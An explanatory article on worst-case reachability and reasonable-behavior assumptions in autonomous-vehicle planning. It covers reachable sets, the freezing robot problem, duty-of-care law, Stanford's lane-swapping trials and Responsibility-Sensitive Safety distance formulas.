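# Reasonable-Behavior Assumptions and Worst-Case Reachability in Autonomous Driving

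## Why a self-driving car must assume something about other drivers

A self-driving car plans its path among drivers, cyclists and pedestrians whose next moves it cannot predict with certainty. Its designers must decide in advance which of those moves the car has to handle safely, and they cannot include all of them. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, illustrate this with a car in the middle lane of a highway, surrounded by other cars. If a neighboring car swerves into it, the middle car has nowhere to go. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time, and nothing the middle car can do meets that definition. Forbidding the car to get into this position "amounts to staying in the parking lot," they write, because every highway with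 more than two lanes leads to it.

Nearby drivers could hit a self-driving car even if it had perfect sensors and fast computers and drove perfectly. Any claim that the car will not crash therefore depends on the assumption, stated or not, that other people will refrain from certain actions, which the designer has to specify.

### Control sets and reachable sets

The ego vehicle is the vehicle whose decisions engineers are analyzing. The adversary set is the collection of actions by other road users against which the ego vehicle must remain safe. Designers imagine an adversary who picks the worst action in the set, because a car that stays safe against that action also stays safe against the milder ones. The term doesn't imply that other road users are malicious.

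The adversary set depends on the control set, which is the accelerations and steering inputs that the designer assumes a vehicle can choose. Traditionally, the control set includes everything that the engine, brakes and tires allow. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* that a designer may restrict it to reflect how people behave in dangerous situations. Restricting another vehicle's control set shrinks the adversary set.

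Suppose a van in the next lane is traveling at 30 meters per second (108 km/h) and can brake at 8 m/s² and speed up at 3 m/s². One second from now it could be anywhere on a stretch of road 5.5 meters long. After two seconds the stretch is 22 meters long, and after three it is nearly 50. If the van can also steer, the stretch widens into a fan that soon covers the neighboring lanes. The fan shows the van's forward reachable set, which is all the states (position, speed, heading) it could be in after a given time. If the designer assumes that the driver will brake no harder than 4 m/s² and speed up no faster than 1 m/s², the two-second stretch shrinks from 22 meters to 10, even though the van's physical capabilities haven't changed.

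A backward reachable set starts from the crash. Imagine playing a film of the collision in reverse and stopping at the last frame in which the ego vehicle still had a way out. Every state between that frame and the impact belongs to the set: from there the van can force a collision whatever the ego vehicle does. On the road this looks like a zone around the ego vehicle, whose shape depends on both vehicles' speeds and headings. (Computing it means solving a differential equation for a game between two players.)

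The forward set is more pessimistic than the backward set. A safety check with forward sets looks for any overlap between the van's set and the ego vehicle's. Leung and colleagues note that this is equivalent to a game in which both drivers are trying to crash. The backward set is computed assuming the ego driver does everything possible to escape, so it excludes many situations in which the forward sets overlap.

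The same paper defines a safety concept as a rule that measures the safety of each traffic situation and gives the actions that preserve safety there. In one example, car A is merging into a highway lane where car B is already moving fast. Leung and colleagues reduced B's steering and acceleration limits because they considered B less responsible for avoiding a crash. They left A its full steering and acceleration but capped its speed. These limits, based on a judgment about who should yield, gave the unsafe zone, the region of road A must avoid, a substantially different shape than equal limits did.

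### Sets that are too large and too small

If the designer assumes that other drivers might do anything physically possible, the ego vehicle will often have no action in dense traffic that is safe against all of those behaviors, so it stops or never pulls out. In other situations, its only escape is to brake hard or swerve because a van might move into its lane. Even if the van was never going to move over, the driver of a truck behind the ego vehicle now has to react to an emergency stop, and the maneuver can hurt people who were in no danger before it.

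Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a seemingly careful rule requires that the car never affect anyone else. The car would change lanes only into a gap large enough for everyone to carry on undisturbed, and they argue that in most societies it would block traffic. They also consider a car that allows for unlimited braking by the vehicle in front. It would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already standing still, which would make normal traffic flow impossible.

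A set that is too small can instead lead to a collision. If the ego vehicle chooses its following distance by assuming a limit on how hard the car ahead will brake, it may hit that car if the braking exceeds the limit. Nobody can look up the correct limit, because the ego vehicle cannot determine what brakes the other car has.

*MPPI Planning with Gaussian Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (Mundane, 2026) shows both failures in simulation. A small robot had 20 seconds to reach a goal 14 meters down a corridor, with up to seven pedestrians in the way. One version of the planner treated each pedestrian as a fixed point, which is nearly the smallest set of movements it could assume. In the densest setting, it collided in 82 of 100 runs. The other version projected the pedestrians' motion forward and heavily penalized the space in front of them. It had no collisions in 300 runs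 across three densities, but in the densest setting it ran out of time in 59 of 100. Neither planner uses an explicit adversary set, so the results illustrate the trade-off but don't measure it for cars. The simulated pedestrians also walk in fixed lines and circles, without stepping aside as real ones do.

### The freezing robot problem

The first clear account of paralysis came from research on robots in crowds, and it centers on stepping aside. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called it the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary maneuvers.

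Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that better predictions of individual walkers could not, in general, keep a robot from freezing in a crowd. Even if the planner knew every person's future path perfectly, it would treat those paths as fixed, and the robot would have to find a way through the space they left. In a room of fixed size, that space runs out as people are added. Uncertainty makes the problem worse, because under a simple forecast the region each person might occupy grows every second until the regions fill the room. Many researchers therefore tried to shrink those regions with better models of individual walkers.

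Even without a dense crowd, a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can force the robot into a wide detour, although they would have let it through. In one run in a Caltech cafeteria, the robot hit the wall while trying to get out of people's way.

A planner that treats people's paths as fixed ignores how people in a crowd adjust to one another and make room. Its forecast can be exact about where they would walk if the robot were absent and still be wrong about where they will walk once it approaches. Trautman built a model that predicts the robot and the people jointly, and tested it against other planners in a cafeteria at peak hours, over 488 runs. At densities near one person per square meter, the best version of the joint model did about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.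 This is good evidence from real diners, but the robot was slow, and a driver who fails to make room at highway speed does much more harm than a diner who fails to make room for a robot.

Assuming that everybody will make room is no better. Trautman considered a model in which all the people give way to the robot and rejected it because the result would be "overaggressive and potentially dangerous." His later paper, *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017), states that underestimating cooperation makes a robot overcautious and overestimating it makes a robot overaggressive. The joint model partly protects against overestimating cooperation. As the robot nears a person who is not yielding, the observations come to outweigh the initial expectation, and the robot goes around. A robot moving at walking pace usually has time for this correction, but a car often does not.

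Stopping also has drawbacks. According to Caltech's *Prepare Ye Way Droid*, Trautman noticed that passersby generally ignore a robot that moves with purpose, but once it pauses, a crowd may gather and prevent it from moving again.

The problem is still open. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) simulated up to 21 pedestrians in an arena three meters square. A standard geometric method, which computes collision-free velocities assuming that everyone shares the work of avoiding each other, stayed safe but often froze. Their learned policy reached the goal in more than 99 percent of runs and avoided collisions in 86 percent. That collision rate may be tolerable for a small robot, but it plainly isn't for a car. Papers as recent as *TASC* (2026) repeat the 2010 diagnosis for planners that do not model how people make room.

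### The duty of care

Human drivers in the middle lane also have no absolutely safe action available, yet the law lets them drive. Under tort law, the law of civil wrongs and compensation, a person owes a duty of care to others. In *Bourhill v Young* (1942), the House of Lords described a motorcyclist's duty as reasonable care to avoid injuring people whom the rider can reasonably foresee injuring. The duty does not cover injuries that are merely possible. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, the Lords observed that if people had to guard against every possible accident, "no one could safely fly" an aircraft or drive a car. The Supreme Court of Canada had reasoned similarly in *Ouellet v. Cloutier* (1947), quoted in Alexi's *The law of the road*, that a danger calls for caution once it is probable enough to be among the things people normally foresee,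 and that a stricter rule would make any practical activity impossible. Mobileye's engineers applied the same reasoning to software seventy years later in their parking-lot argument.

People have argued for just as long about where to draw the line. The Spectator (1950) reported a remark by the Law Lords that a new pedestrian-crossing regulation, taken literally, would immobilize all traffic. Commercial Motor's *Safety Run Wild* (1959) complained that a High Court ruling against London Transport obliged drivers to anticipate the folly of others, and predicted that main-road traffic would come to a halt, which did not happen. Warnings of paralysis deserve some discount when they come from an industry that would bear the cost of more caution, including today's industry.

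Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues modeled their rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, on the duty of care. In their interpretation, a driver makes reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do, and a self-driving car should do the same. It should never cause an accident, and it should leave enough margin to make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. The duty of care is awkward to turn into rules for a car because courts decide what was reasonable after an accident, one case at a time, whereas a car needs numbers beforehand. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues wanted regulators to choose those numbers.

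The engineering association IEEE (2022), in presenting its standard on such assumptions, defined "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence." A pedestrian at the curb could leap into the road at any moment, but drivers routinely pass pedestrians without preparing for that. The definition fits the intuition that they need not prepare for it, but it sets no threshold for a credible rate.

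### A bounded worst case and a forecast

Many planners use a probabilistic forecast instead of a bounded set of actions. They weigh each possible future by its likelihood and choose the action with the best expected outcome. In a bounded worst-case approach, the designer may use probability to decide which actions by other drivers belong in the set, but the planner then gives full weight to every action in the set, however unlikely, and ignores the rest.

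A truck ahead may brake with full force only once in a great many hours. An expected-cost calculation gives that event very little weight unless the designer assigns an enormous penalty to a crash, so the ego vehicle may follow closely. A bounded worst-case analysis requires the ego vehicle to always keep enough distance for full braking if that behavior is in the set it considers, and otherwise provides no assurance of safety when the truck does brake that hard.

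Forecasting does not by itself prevent paralysis, since the planners in Trautman's analysis minimized expected cost and still froze. Forecasting also gives up the safety guarantee. Mundane states that the penalty around each pedestrian is soft, so the planner gives less weight to a path through a dangerous region but never strictly excludes it. Zero collisions in 300 runs therefore does not guarantee safety, and is statistically compatible with a true collision rate of up to about one percent.

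Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue against trying to show safety by counting miles. They estimate that human driving results in about one fatal accident per million hours, and they want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take on the order of a billion hours, or thirty billion miles, and testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Even that much driving would be weak evidence. They prove that a car whose true rate is one accident per N hours has at least a 13 percent chance of driving N hours without one.

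Limiting the worst case to a set of assumed behaviors splits the problem in two. Engineers can sometimes prove whether the planning software avoids causing a collision as long as everyone else stays within that set. They still need data from the road to measure how often real people act outside it.

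## Full worst-case reachability tested on a real car

The most cautious adversary set contains every maneuver that the other car's engine, brakes and tires allow. Researchers at Stanford University built a controller that assumes nearly this full set and ran it in a full-size car. They used backward reachable sets, and a calculation with forward sets shows why.

### How far a car can get in three seconds

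The car in the next lane can be modeled as a point that can accelerate at 8 m/s² in any direction, roughly the limit for tires on dry pavement. If it keeps its speed and heading, it arrives at a predictable spot. Accelerating at a rate $a$ for $t$ seconds can carry it up to $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ away from that spot, which is 4 m after one second, 16 m after two and 36 m after three. Its forward reachable set is a disk that moves down the road at the car's current speed while its radius grows with the square of time. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses this kind of bound for the area a vehicle can physically reach, and also assumes that vehicles don't drive backward.

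A point that can accelerate sideways at 8 m/s² can cross a 3.5 m lane in $\sqrt{2 \times 3.5/8}$, or 0.94 seconds. With a sideways limit of 1 m/s², the crossing takes 2.6 seconds, and after three seconds the point is at most 4.5 m to the side instead of 36 m.

If the ego vehicle is beside this car at the same speed and its planner must stay out of the 8 m/s² disk, driving straight on fails after 0.94 seconds, when the edge of the disk reaches the middle of the ego vehicle's lane. Braking hardly helps. At 8 m/s² the ego vehicle falls back 36 m in three seconds, but the disk has also grown to 36 m, and the ego vehicle's center ends up only 17 cm outside it, much less than half the width of a car. The ego vehicle can escape only by accelerating sideways, away from the other car, at close to the limit. That takes it out of its lane within a second, and a third car on the far side would block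 this route too. The planner then either rejects every plan and is paralyzed, or makes an emergency swerve even though the driver beside it has done nothing.

### The game behind the backward set

The disk is such an obstacle because the planner commits to a path before considering where the other car might go. In traffic, the ego vehicle keeps watching the other car and can respond. If the other car accelerates toward it at 8 m/s², it can accelerate away at 8 m/s², and the gap doesn't close. For two such points traveling side by side at equal speed, the backward reachable set doesn't include their state, however long the time horizon. This argument assumes the ego vehicle responds instantly and has room to move.

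For real vehicle models, engineers find the backward set by solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. Leung and colleagues, whose 2021 paper on safety concepts the previous section introduced, write it for an ego vehicle A and another car B as

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\min\{0,H\}=0,\qquad V(z,0)=\ell(z),\qquad\text{where}\quad H=\max_{u_A}\,\min_{u_B}\ \nabla V\cdot f(z,u_A,u_B).$$

- $z$ is the joint state of the two cars, such as their relative position, relative heading and speeds.
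- $\ell(z)$ is the distance between them. It is negative when they overlap.
- $V(z,t)$, the value, is the smallest distance the cars will reach within the next $|t|$ seconds if A does its best to stay clear and B does its best to collide. Time runs backward from zero, so $t$ is negative.
- $f$ describes how the state changes when the cars apply the controls $u_A$ and $u_B$. Its product with the gradient $\nabla V$ is the rate at which the value rises or falls as they drive.
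- The max and the min are the players' moves, and $H$ is the rate that results from them. A picks the control from its control set $\mathcal{U}_A$ that raises the value fastest, and B picks the one from $\mathcal{U}_B$ that lowers it fastest.
- The term $\min\{0,H\}$ lets the value fall but never rise as the horizon lengthens. A collision two seconds from now still counts if the cars have separated again by the third second.

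A solver starts from the states in which the cars already overlap and steps backward in time. The states with a negative value at the end make up the backward reachable set.

B's minimum sits inside A's maximum, so B moves second, knowing what A is doing at that instant. B cannot see A's later moves. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) expresses this restriction by allowing the adversary only "non-anticipative strategies." In many car models, including the one used at Stanford, moving second gives B no advantage, because the two drivers' controls enter the equations of motion as separate terms in a sum, so B's best choice is the same whatever A picks. The set is smaller than a forward analysis would suggest because A chooses again at every instant, based on what B has done so far.

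### Three choices that define a safety concept

Leung and colleagues show that many safety concepts are versions of this equation. A designer must decide how the cars react to each other, which controls they may use, and what counts as unsafe.

The max and the min determine how the cars react. Replacing A's max with a min gives the comparison of forward reachable sets, in which both drivers in effect cooperate to crash. The two sets overlap whenever some sequence of controls for A and some sequence for B would bring the cars to the same place, so the ego vehicle guards against its own worst driving as well as the other car's. In the side-by-side example, the two disks touch after only 0.66 seconds because each car has to cover half the distance.

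The control sets $\mathcal{U}_A$ and $\mathcal{U}_B$ can vary with the situation. In one example, Leung and colleagues cut each car's steering limit to a fifth at top speed and its acceleration limit to a fifth at the lowest speed, which noticeably changed the unsafe set. They picked those numbers by hand and expect driving data to yield better ones. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety restricts the control sets much further, to a single fixed deceleration for each car, so it doesn't require solving a game.

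Designers usually define "unsafe" by distance alone, but $\ell$ can also reflect how severe a crash would be, for instance by scoring a head-on or side-on impact as worse than other contact. This matters most when every option leads to a collision, since distance alone is of little use in identifying the least harmful crash.

A full worst-case controller uses the max-min game, every feasible control and plain distance.

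### The lane-swapping trials

In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2019), Leung, Schmerling and colleagues tested such a controller on X1, a research car of nearly two metric tons with electronically controlled steering, throttle and brakes. The maneuver was a traffic weave, in which two cars start side by side and must swap lanes within a limited time and distance, as cars do where an on-ramp and an off-ramp share a stretch of highway.

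X1 was the only full-size car in the trials. In most of them, the human driver used a joystick to steer a virtual car whose exact position was available to X1. These trials averaged about 8 m/s (29 km/h), scaled down from a highway version at 28 m/s. In others, run at about 4 m/s, the opponent was a 1/10-scale radio-controlled car with a mast that X1's laser scanners could detect. The drivers sometimes swerved blindly toward X1.

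The adversary set gave the human car the same power, steering and friction limits as X1, so even this "full" worst case rests on an assumption about the other car. With equal limits, a human car that starts far enough away can never catch X1, so the backward set stops growing as the horizon lengthens, and one computation covers all future time. If the other car were faster or more agile, the set might never stop growing, in which case the guarantee would hold only for a fixed number of seconds.

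The model had seven states: the human car's position relative to X1 (two numbers), its relative heading, its speed, X1's forward and sideways speeds, and the rate at which X1 was turning. The group divided this space into a grid of about ten million points and solved the equation at each one, which took about 70 hours on an eight-core desktop processor. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2018), the first version of the work, reported about 16 hours for a grid of the same size. Even ten million points are sparse when spread over seven dimensions, and neighboring points in this grid lay 2.5 m apart along the road and more than 80 cm apart across it.

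The car looked up the stored values while driving. A planner with a probabilistic forecast of the human driver proposed a path about three times a second, and a tracking controller turned it into steering and force commands 100 times a second. The group compared three versions of the tracking controller:

- The tracking-only controller followed the planned path and ignored the backward set.
- The switching controller dropped the plan whenever the value fell to a small threshold and applied the optimal avoidance control, the $u_A$ that achieves the maximum in the equation.
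- The minimally interventional controller kept following the plan as closely as it could, but below the same threshold it considered only controls that would stop the value from falling, $\{u_A : \min_{u_B} \nabla V\cdot f \geq 0\}$.

When a control enters the equations linearly, the optimal avoidance control lies at one end of its permitted range, so it is as extreme for a slight threat as for a severe one. Often more than one control is enough to keep the value from falling, and the third controller chose among these to stay near the plan.

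To compare the controllers, Leung and colleagues measured total safety as the integral of the value over the time it was negative, which counts both the depth and the duration of a violation. Worst-case safety was the lowest value reached. Average efficiency was one minus the car's mean acceleration in units of g, and a second efficiency measure was based on its peak acceleration.

When the human car swerved at X1, the tracking-only controller did not react. The switching controller had the best safety scores, but it often braked hard and swerved sharply, and in one run it went far outside its lane. According to the 2018 paper, it "arguably overreacts." The minimally interventional controller was nearly as safe as the switching one and nearly as efficient as tracking alone. In some faster trials, however, it made a smooth swerve that still took X1 entirely out of its lane.

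The scoring somewhat favors the switching controller, because that controller is designed to maximize the safety score. The score also comes from a model of the car that the trials showed to be wrong in places. The difference in braking and swerving depends much less on that model, since g-forces directly measure how the car moved.

In one simulation, the group compared the reachability-based controller with one that assumed the human car would hold its current speed and heading. When the human car curved into X1's lane, X1 collided with it under the comparison controller, because the forecast changed too late for X1 to escape. The reachability-based controller avoided the crash in the same situation.

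### A swerve away from a car that kept its lane

In another simulation, the human car drove along its own lane, and X1 still swerved to the right. A well-behaved driver can therefore trigger an evasive maneuver, though the run doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary driving, because the group started the two cars inside the backward set to study the swerve. Leung and colleagues add that a human car can cause the swerve by staying in its lane with a small offset toward X1.

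They trace this to the shape of the unsafe region. When the cars run parallel at similar speeds, the region is wide and pear-shaped. It is pear-shaped because X1 can swing its front aside faster than its rear, and wide because of a simplification in the model. To reduce the number of states, the group let the human car change the curvature of its path instantly, which no real car can do, while X1's curvature could change only gradually. In the model, the human car could therefore swerve before X1 could get away, so driving alongside it looked dangerous.

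The model erred in the other direction about X1 itself, overstating how quickly it could steer. The computation let the steering jump instantly to any angle, but the real steering takes about two seconds to move from one end of its range to the other. The computed escapes therefore included some that X1 could not perform. In every trial and simulation the value dipped below zero, which the theory rules out for a controller that acts in time. In one run it fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. A value of −0.3 means roughly a 30 cm overlap if both sides play perfectly from then on. The human drivers did not play perfectly, and X1 avoided colliding with them.

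A larger safety margin would not have solved the problem. Two cars side by side at 8 m/s start with a value of about 0.5, so a threshold high enough to give the steering time to respond would have pushed X1 out of its lane immediately, even next to a cooperative driver. The group proposes a better model, with one more state for X1's steering and one for the human car's turning. They also doubt that absolute safety can realistically be guaranteed on a crowded road, and suggest treating the value inside the unsafe set as a cost, so that a car with no safe option left chooses a slower or glancing impact.

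### When to intervene and how hard

The lane-keeping case and the switching controller's violent swerves have different causes, though both look like excessive caution. The adversary set and the models of both cars determine the boundary of the unsafe region, and therefore when the ego vehicle intervenes, while the controller determines how hard it intervenes. A gentler controller would still have reacted to the car in the next lane. A smaller adversary set would have made the switching controller swerve less often, but no less violently.

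The lane-keeping simulation isolates the second cause. The group ran it three times with the same human car and the same unsafe set, changing only how X1 handled a wall along the edge of the road. With no wall, X1 left the road on the right, then overshot on the left as it hurried to finish the lane swap. When the controller checked its distance to the wall along its whole planned path, X1 steered back smoothly. When the wall had its own backward reachable set, X1 did not react to it until the last possible moment, then braked almost to a standstill and turned the wheel as far as it would go. A controller that intervenes only at the boundary of such a set can therefore be abrupt even if it was designed to interfere as little as possible. The group concluded that a backward reachable set is unsuitable for a wall because a wall does not move.

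*DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in quarter-scale simulations of U-turns across oncoming traffic. Two of the planners tested used the same worst-case value function, and neither collided in 100 trials. One switched to an avoidance controller near the boundary. Its jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) averaged 6.40 m/s³, and it took an average of 7.39 seconds to complete the turn. The other used the value function earlier, to steer its search toward safe paths, and then corrected the chosen control as little as possible. It averaged 2.78 m/s³ and 4.7 seconds. The two planners also searched for paths in different ways, so the avoidance controller may not account for the whole difference.

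Both the Stanford controller and DualShield's penalize violations of the safety condition heavily but don't forbid them. If no control satisfies the condition, the software chooses one that violates it as little as possible instead of returning no answer. This keeps the car moving but gives up the formal guarantee in the most dangerous situations.

### Larger models and the dispute over caution

The remedy proposed at Stanford would be hard to compute because each added state multiplies the size of the grid. Two more states with nine grid points each would make the grid 81 times larger. If computing time grew in proportion, it would rise from 70 hours to almost eight months.

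Faster hardware helps with small models. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved a three-state pursuit game in 9 milliseconds and a four-state game in 16 milliseconds on a single graphics processor. At that speed, a robot can continually recompute its unsafe set as its assumptions change, instead of relying on one computed beforehand. However, the Stanford model needs more than four states.

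Neural networks can replace the grid. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, trained networks to approximate the value function on problems with up to 80 dimensions, and used the method to keep a radio-controlled car from colliding. *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025) learned a collision-avoidance set for cars that share control with a human driver, and tested it in real-world experiments. The results are less certain, because a network that is slightly wrong may label a dangerous state as safe. *ConDR* (2026) addresses this by training the network to overestimate the unsafe set, so its errors should cause unneeded interventions more often than missed ones.

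*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for steering delay on a full-size car. Its eight-state model limits how fast the steering angle can change, so the computation doesn't assume the car can swerve instantly. A professional driver tried to force the car out of a marked corridor at up to 20.8 m/s, with accelerations close to 1 g. The car's center of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session, but the software altered the driver's commands 84 percent of the time. The learned set is not formally certified, and the only hazard in these tests was the edge of the track. An opposing driver is harder to handle because a second car adds states to the model and its driver can choose how to move.

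Their simulations also show that a pessimistic assumption can cause the failure it is meant to prevent. With a true friction coefficient of 0.92, overestimating it by 0.20 sent the car out of the corridor in 43 percent of runs. Underestimating it by 0.20 did so in 40 percent, because the software intervened as if the car had little grip and its commands pushed the car out.

Researchers still disagree about whether worst-case methods are too cautious for traffic, partly because critics and defenders often have different sets in mind. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) and *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) object that worst-case sets can leave a planner with no feasible path. Much of their criticism concerns forward sets, and there the calculations support it. *Safety with Agency* (2025) complains more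 broadly that guarding against the worst human decisions may make robots overly conservative. The Stanford results support a narrower version of that complaint, because backward sets avoid much of the paralysis but can still make a car evade a neighbor who is driving normally.

Few studies have directly measured how much progress a vehicle loses when its planner assumes the worst of others. Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, simulated pairs of powered wheelchairs traveling together. When each planner assumed the worst of its partner, the pair made less progress, and in one direction of travel stalls rose from 0.08 to 0.42 per run. The loss of progress was only about one and a half times its standard error, and partners traveling together differ greatly from strangers on a highway.

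Engineers who use the method today sometimes limit what they assume the other driver can do. In DualShield, the ego vehicle could turn at up to 60 degrees per second, but the computation assumed oncoming cars would turn at no more than 10. Yang and colleagues describe the result as safety against worst-case maneuvers, but their worst case excludes most of the sharp turns their own car could make.

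## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the Safety Force Field

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed at Mobileye in 2017, places much tighter limits on the assumed behavior of other drivers than the Stanford controller did. Its central rule is a one-line formula with a few fixed values for response time, acceleration and braking.

### Three aims and five rules

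RSS was designed to be sound, useful and efficiently verifiable. "Sound" means that it agrees with how people understand the duty of care. It was also meant to allow a proof that nobody would crash if all road users followed it, a condition called utopia. "Useful" means that the car drives with enough agility to keep traffic moving. Efficient verification matters because a harmless-looking action may lead, many steps later, to an accident that is the car's fault, and no engineer can trace every such chain in advance. The rules were therefore meant to require checking only the present situation.

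They started from five pieces of common sense:

1. Don't run into the car ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way, and never seize it.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can prevent an accident without causing another, do so.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety expresses these rules mathematically by defining a safe distance for each pair of cars. A situation becomes dangerous when the cars are closer than that, and the proper response is what each car must then do.

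### Following another car

On a single lane, the main threat to the car behind is sudden braking by the car in front. Suppose the rear car travels at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The rear car takes up to $\rho$ seconds to respond, and in the worst case it is still speeding up at its maximum rate $a$ during that time. It covers $v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r+a\rho$. It then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\text{own}}$ and needs another $(v_r+a\rho)^2/2b_{\text{own}}$ to stop. The front car brakes at no more than $b_{\text{front}}$, so it travels at least $v_f^2/2b_{\text{front}}$ before it stops. The initial gap has to cover the difference:

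$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{own}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}\right\}$$

When the ego vehicle is behind, three of the four parameters describe its own behavior, and the fourth, $b_{\text{front}}$, is an assumption about the vehicle ahead.

The formula compares only the two cars' stopping positions, which is enough because the derivation assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear car ($b_{\text{own}}<b_{\text{front}}$). Once their speeds are equal, the front car becomes the slower one, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the start or at the end.

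If the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car's proper response begins. For $\rho$ seconds it may do anything except accelerate faster than $a$. After that it must brake at $b_{\text{own}}$ or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must remain stopped until the gap is safe.

The proof that the rear car never hits the front car works by induction over stretches of the drive:

- The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe, so the first stretch begins safely.
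- While the gap stays safe there can be no collision, because the gap would have to pass through the dangerous range before reaching zero.
- At the moment the gap becomes dangerous it equals $d_{\min}$, the distance from which the proper response avoids a collision even if the front car brakes at $b_{\text{front}}$ until it stops.
- The dangerous stretch ends when the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. Since a stopped car may set off only from a safe gap, the next stretch also begins safely, and the argument repeats.

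The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than $b_{\text{front}}$ or rolls backward.

### What the braking limit buys

Suppose both cars are traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during its response time. The formula then gives these gaps:

| Rear car's response time and braking | Front car brakes at up to 8 m/s² | Up to 12 m/s² | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
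| 1 s, 4 m/s² | 103 m | 122 m | 159 m |
| 0.5 s, 6 m/s² | 39 m | 58 m | 95 m |

In the last column, the front car can stop instantly. Assuming instead that it brakes at no more than 8 m/s² shortens the gap by 56 m, the distance it needs to stop at that rate. Better brakes and faster reactions in the rear car shorten the gap by slightly more, 64 m. For comparison, Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, from the documentation for an open-source RSS library, cites a German rule of thumb that drivers keep a distance in meters equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 54 m here.

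The table includes a column for 12 m/s² because, as Intel notes, modern cars can brake that hard. If the car ahead does so, an ego vehicle that assumes a limit of 8 m/s² and follows at 39 m is 19 m too close. If the ego vehicle accelerates for half a second and then brakes at only 6 m/s², it hits the stationary car ahead at 15 m/s (54 km/h). If it holds its speed for that half second and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops with about 5 m to spare. Exceeding the assumed limit doesn't always cause a crash, because the formula also assumes that the ego vehicle responds about as badly as its own limits permit.

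### Cars side by side

Sideways, each car must leave room for the other to drift toward it. For cars with no sideways speed, RSS assumes that each accelerates toward the other at $a_{\text{lat}}$ for its response time and then brakes sideways at $b_{\text{lat}}$. Each car moves over by

$$s=\tfrac12 a_{\text{lat}}\rho^2+\frac{(a_{\text{lat}}\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{lat}}}$$

The safe lateral distance is the sum of the two values of $s$ plus a small margin for unavoidable wobble. This distance is larger when the cars are already drifting toward each other.

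Intel chose its values by considering two 2 m wide cars centered in neighboring 3 m lanes, which leaves half a meter between each car and the lane line. A human driver with a response time of 2 seconds stays within that half meter if $a_{\text{lat}}$ is 0.2 m/s² and $b_{\text{lat}}$ is 0.8 m/s². The point-shaped car in the previous section could accelerate sideways at 8 m/s², forty times as much. The lower limit lets a car following RSS drive calmly beside another car. But at 0.2 m/s² a car needs at least 5.5 seconds to move over by 3 m, so any quicker lane change toward the ego vehicle falls outside the adversary set.

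A situation counts as dangerous only if both the lateral and the longitudinal distance are unsafe. Cars driving side by side are always too close longitudinally, and cars in the same lane are always too close laterally. If one unsafe distance were enough, overtaking and following would always count as dangerous. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car drifts over from the next lane, the lateral distance became unsafe last, and both cars must stop moving toward each other. If the ego vehicle closes in on a car in its own lane, the ego vehicle must brake.

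When two cars approach each other head-on in one lane, both must brake, and the one driving in the wrong direction must brake harder. For example, each car might be travelling at 10 m/s and accelerate at 2 m/s² during a 1-second response time. If the car in its proper lane then brakes at 3 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s², the safe distance is 64 m.

### Who should choose the numbers

RSS also makes the front car's braking limit a duty. When another car is dangerously close behind, the front car must not brake harder than $b_{\text{front}}$. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, compares such constraints to contracts, because each road user obeys them and may expect the others to do the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set values such as $b_{\text{front}}$, because these determine what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about others. They would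 accept different values for robotic and human drivers and for wet, icy or snowy roads. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* presents RSS as a starting point for debate among carmakers, regulators and the public.

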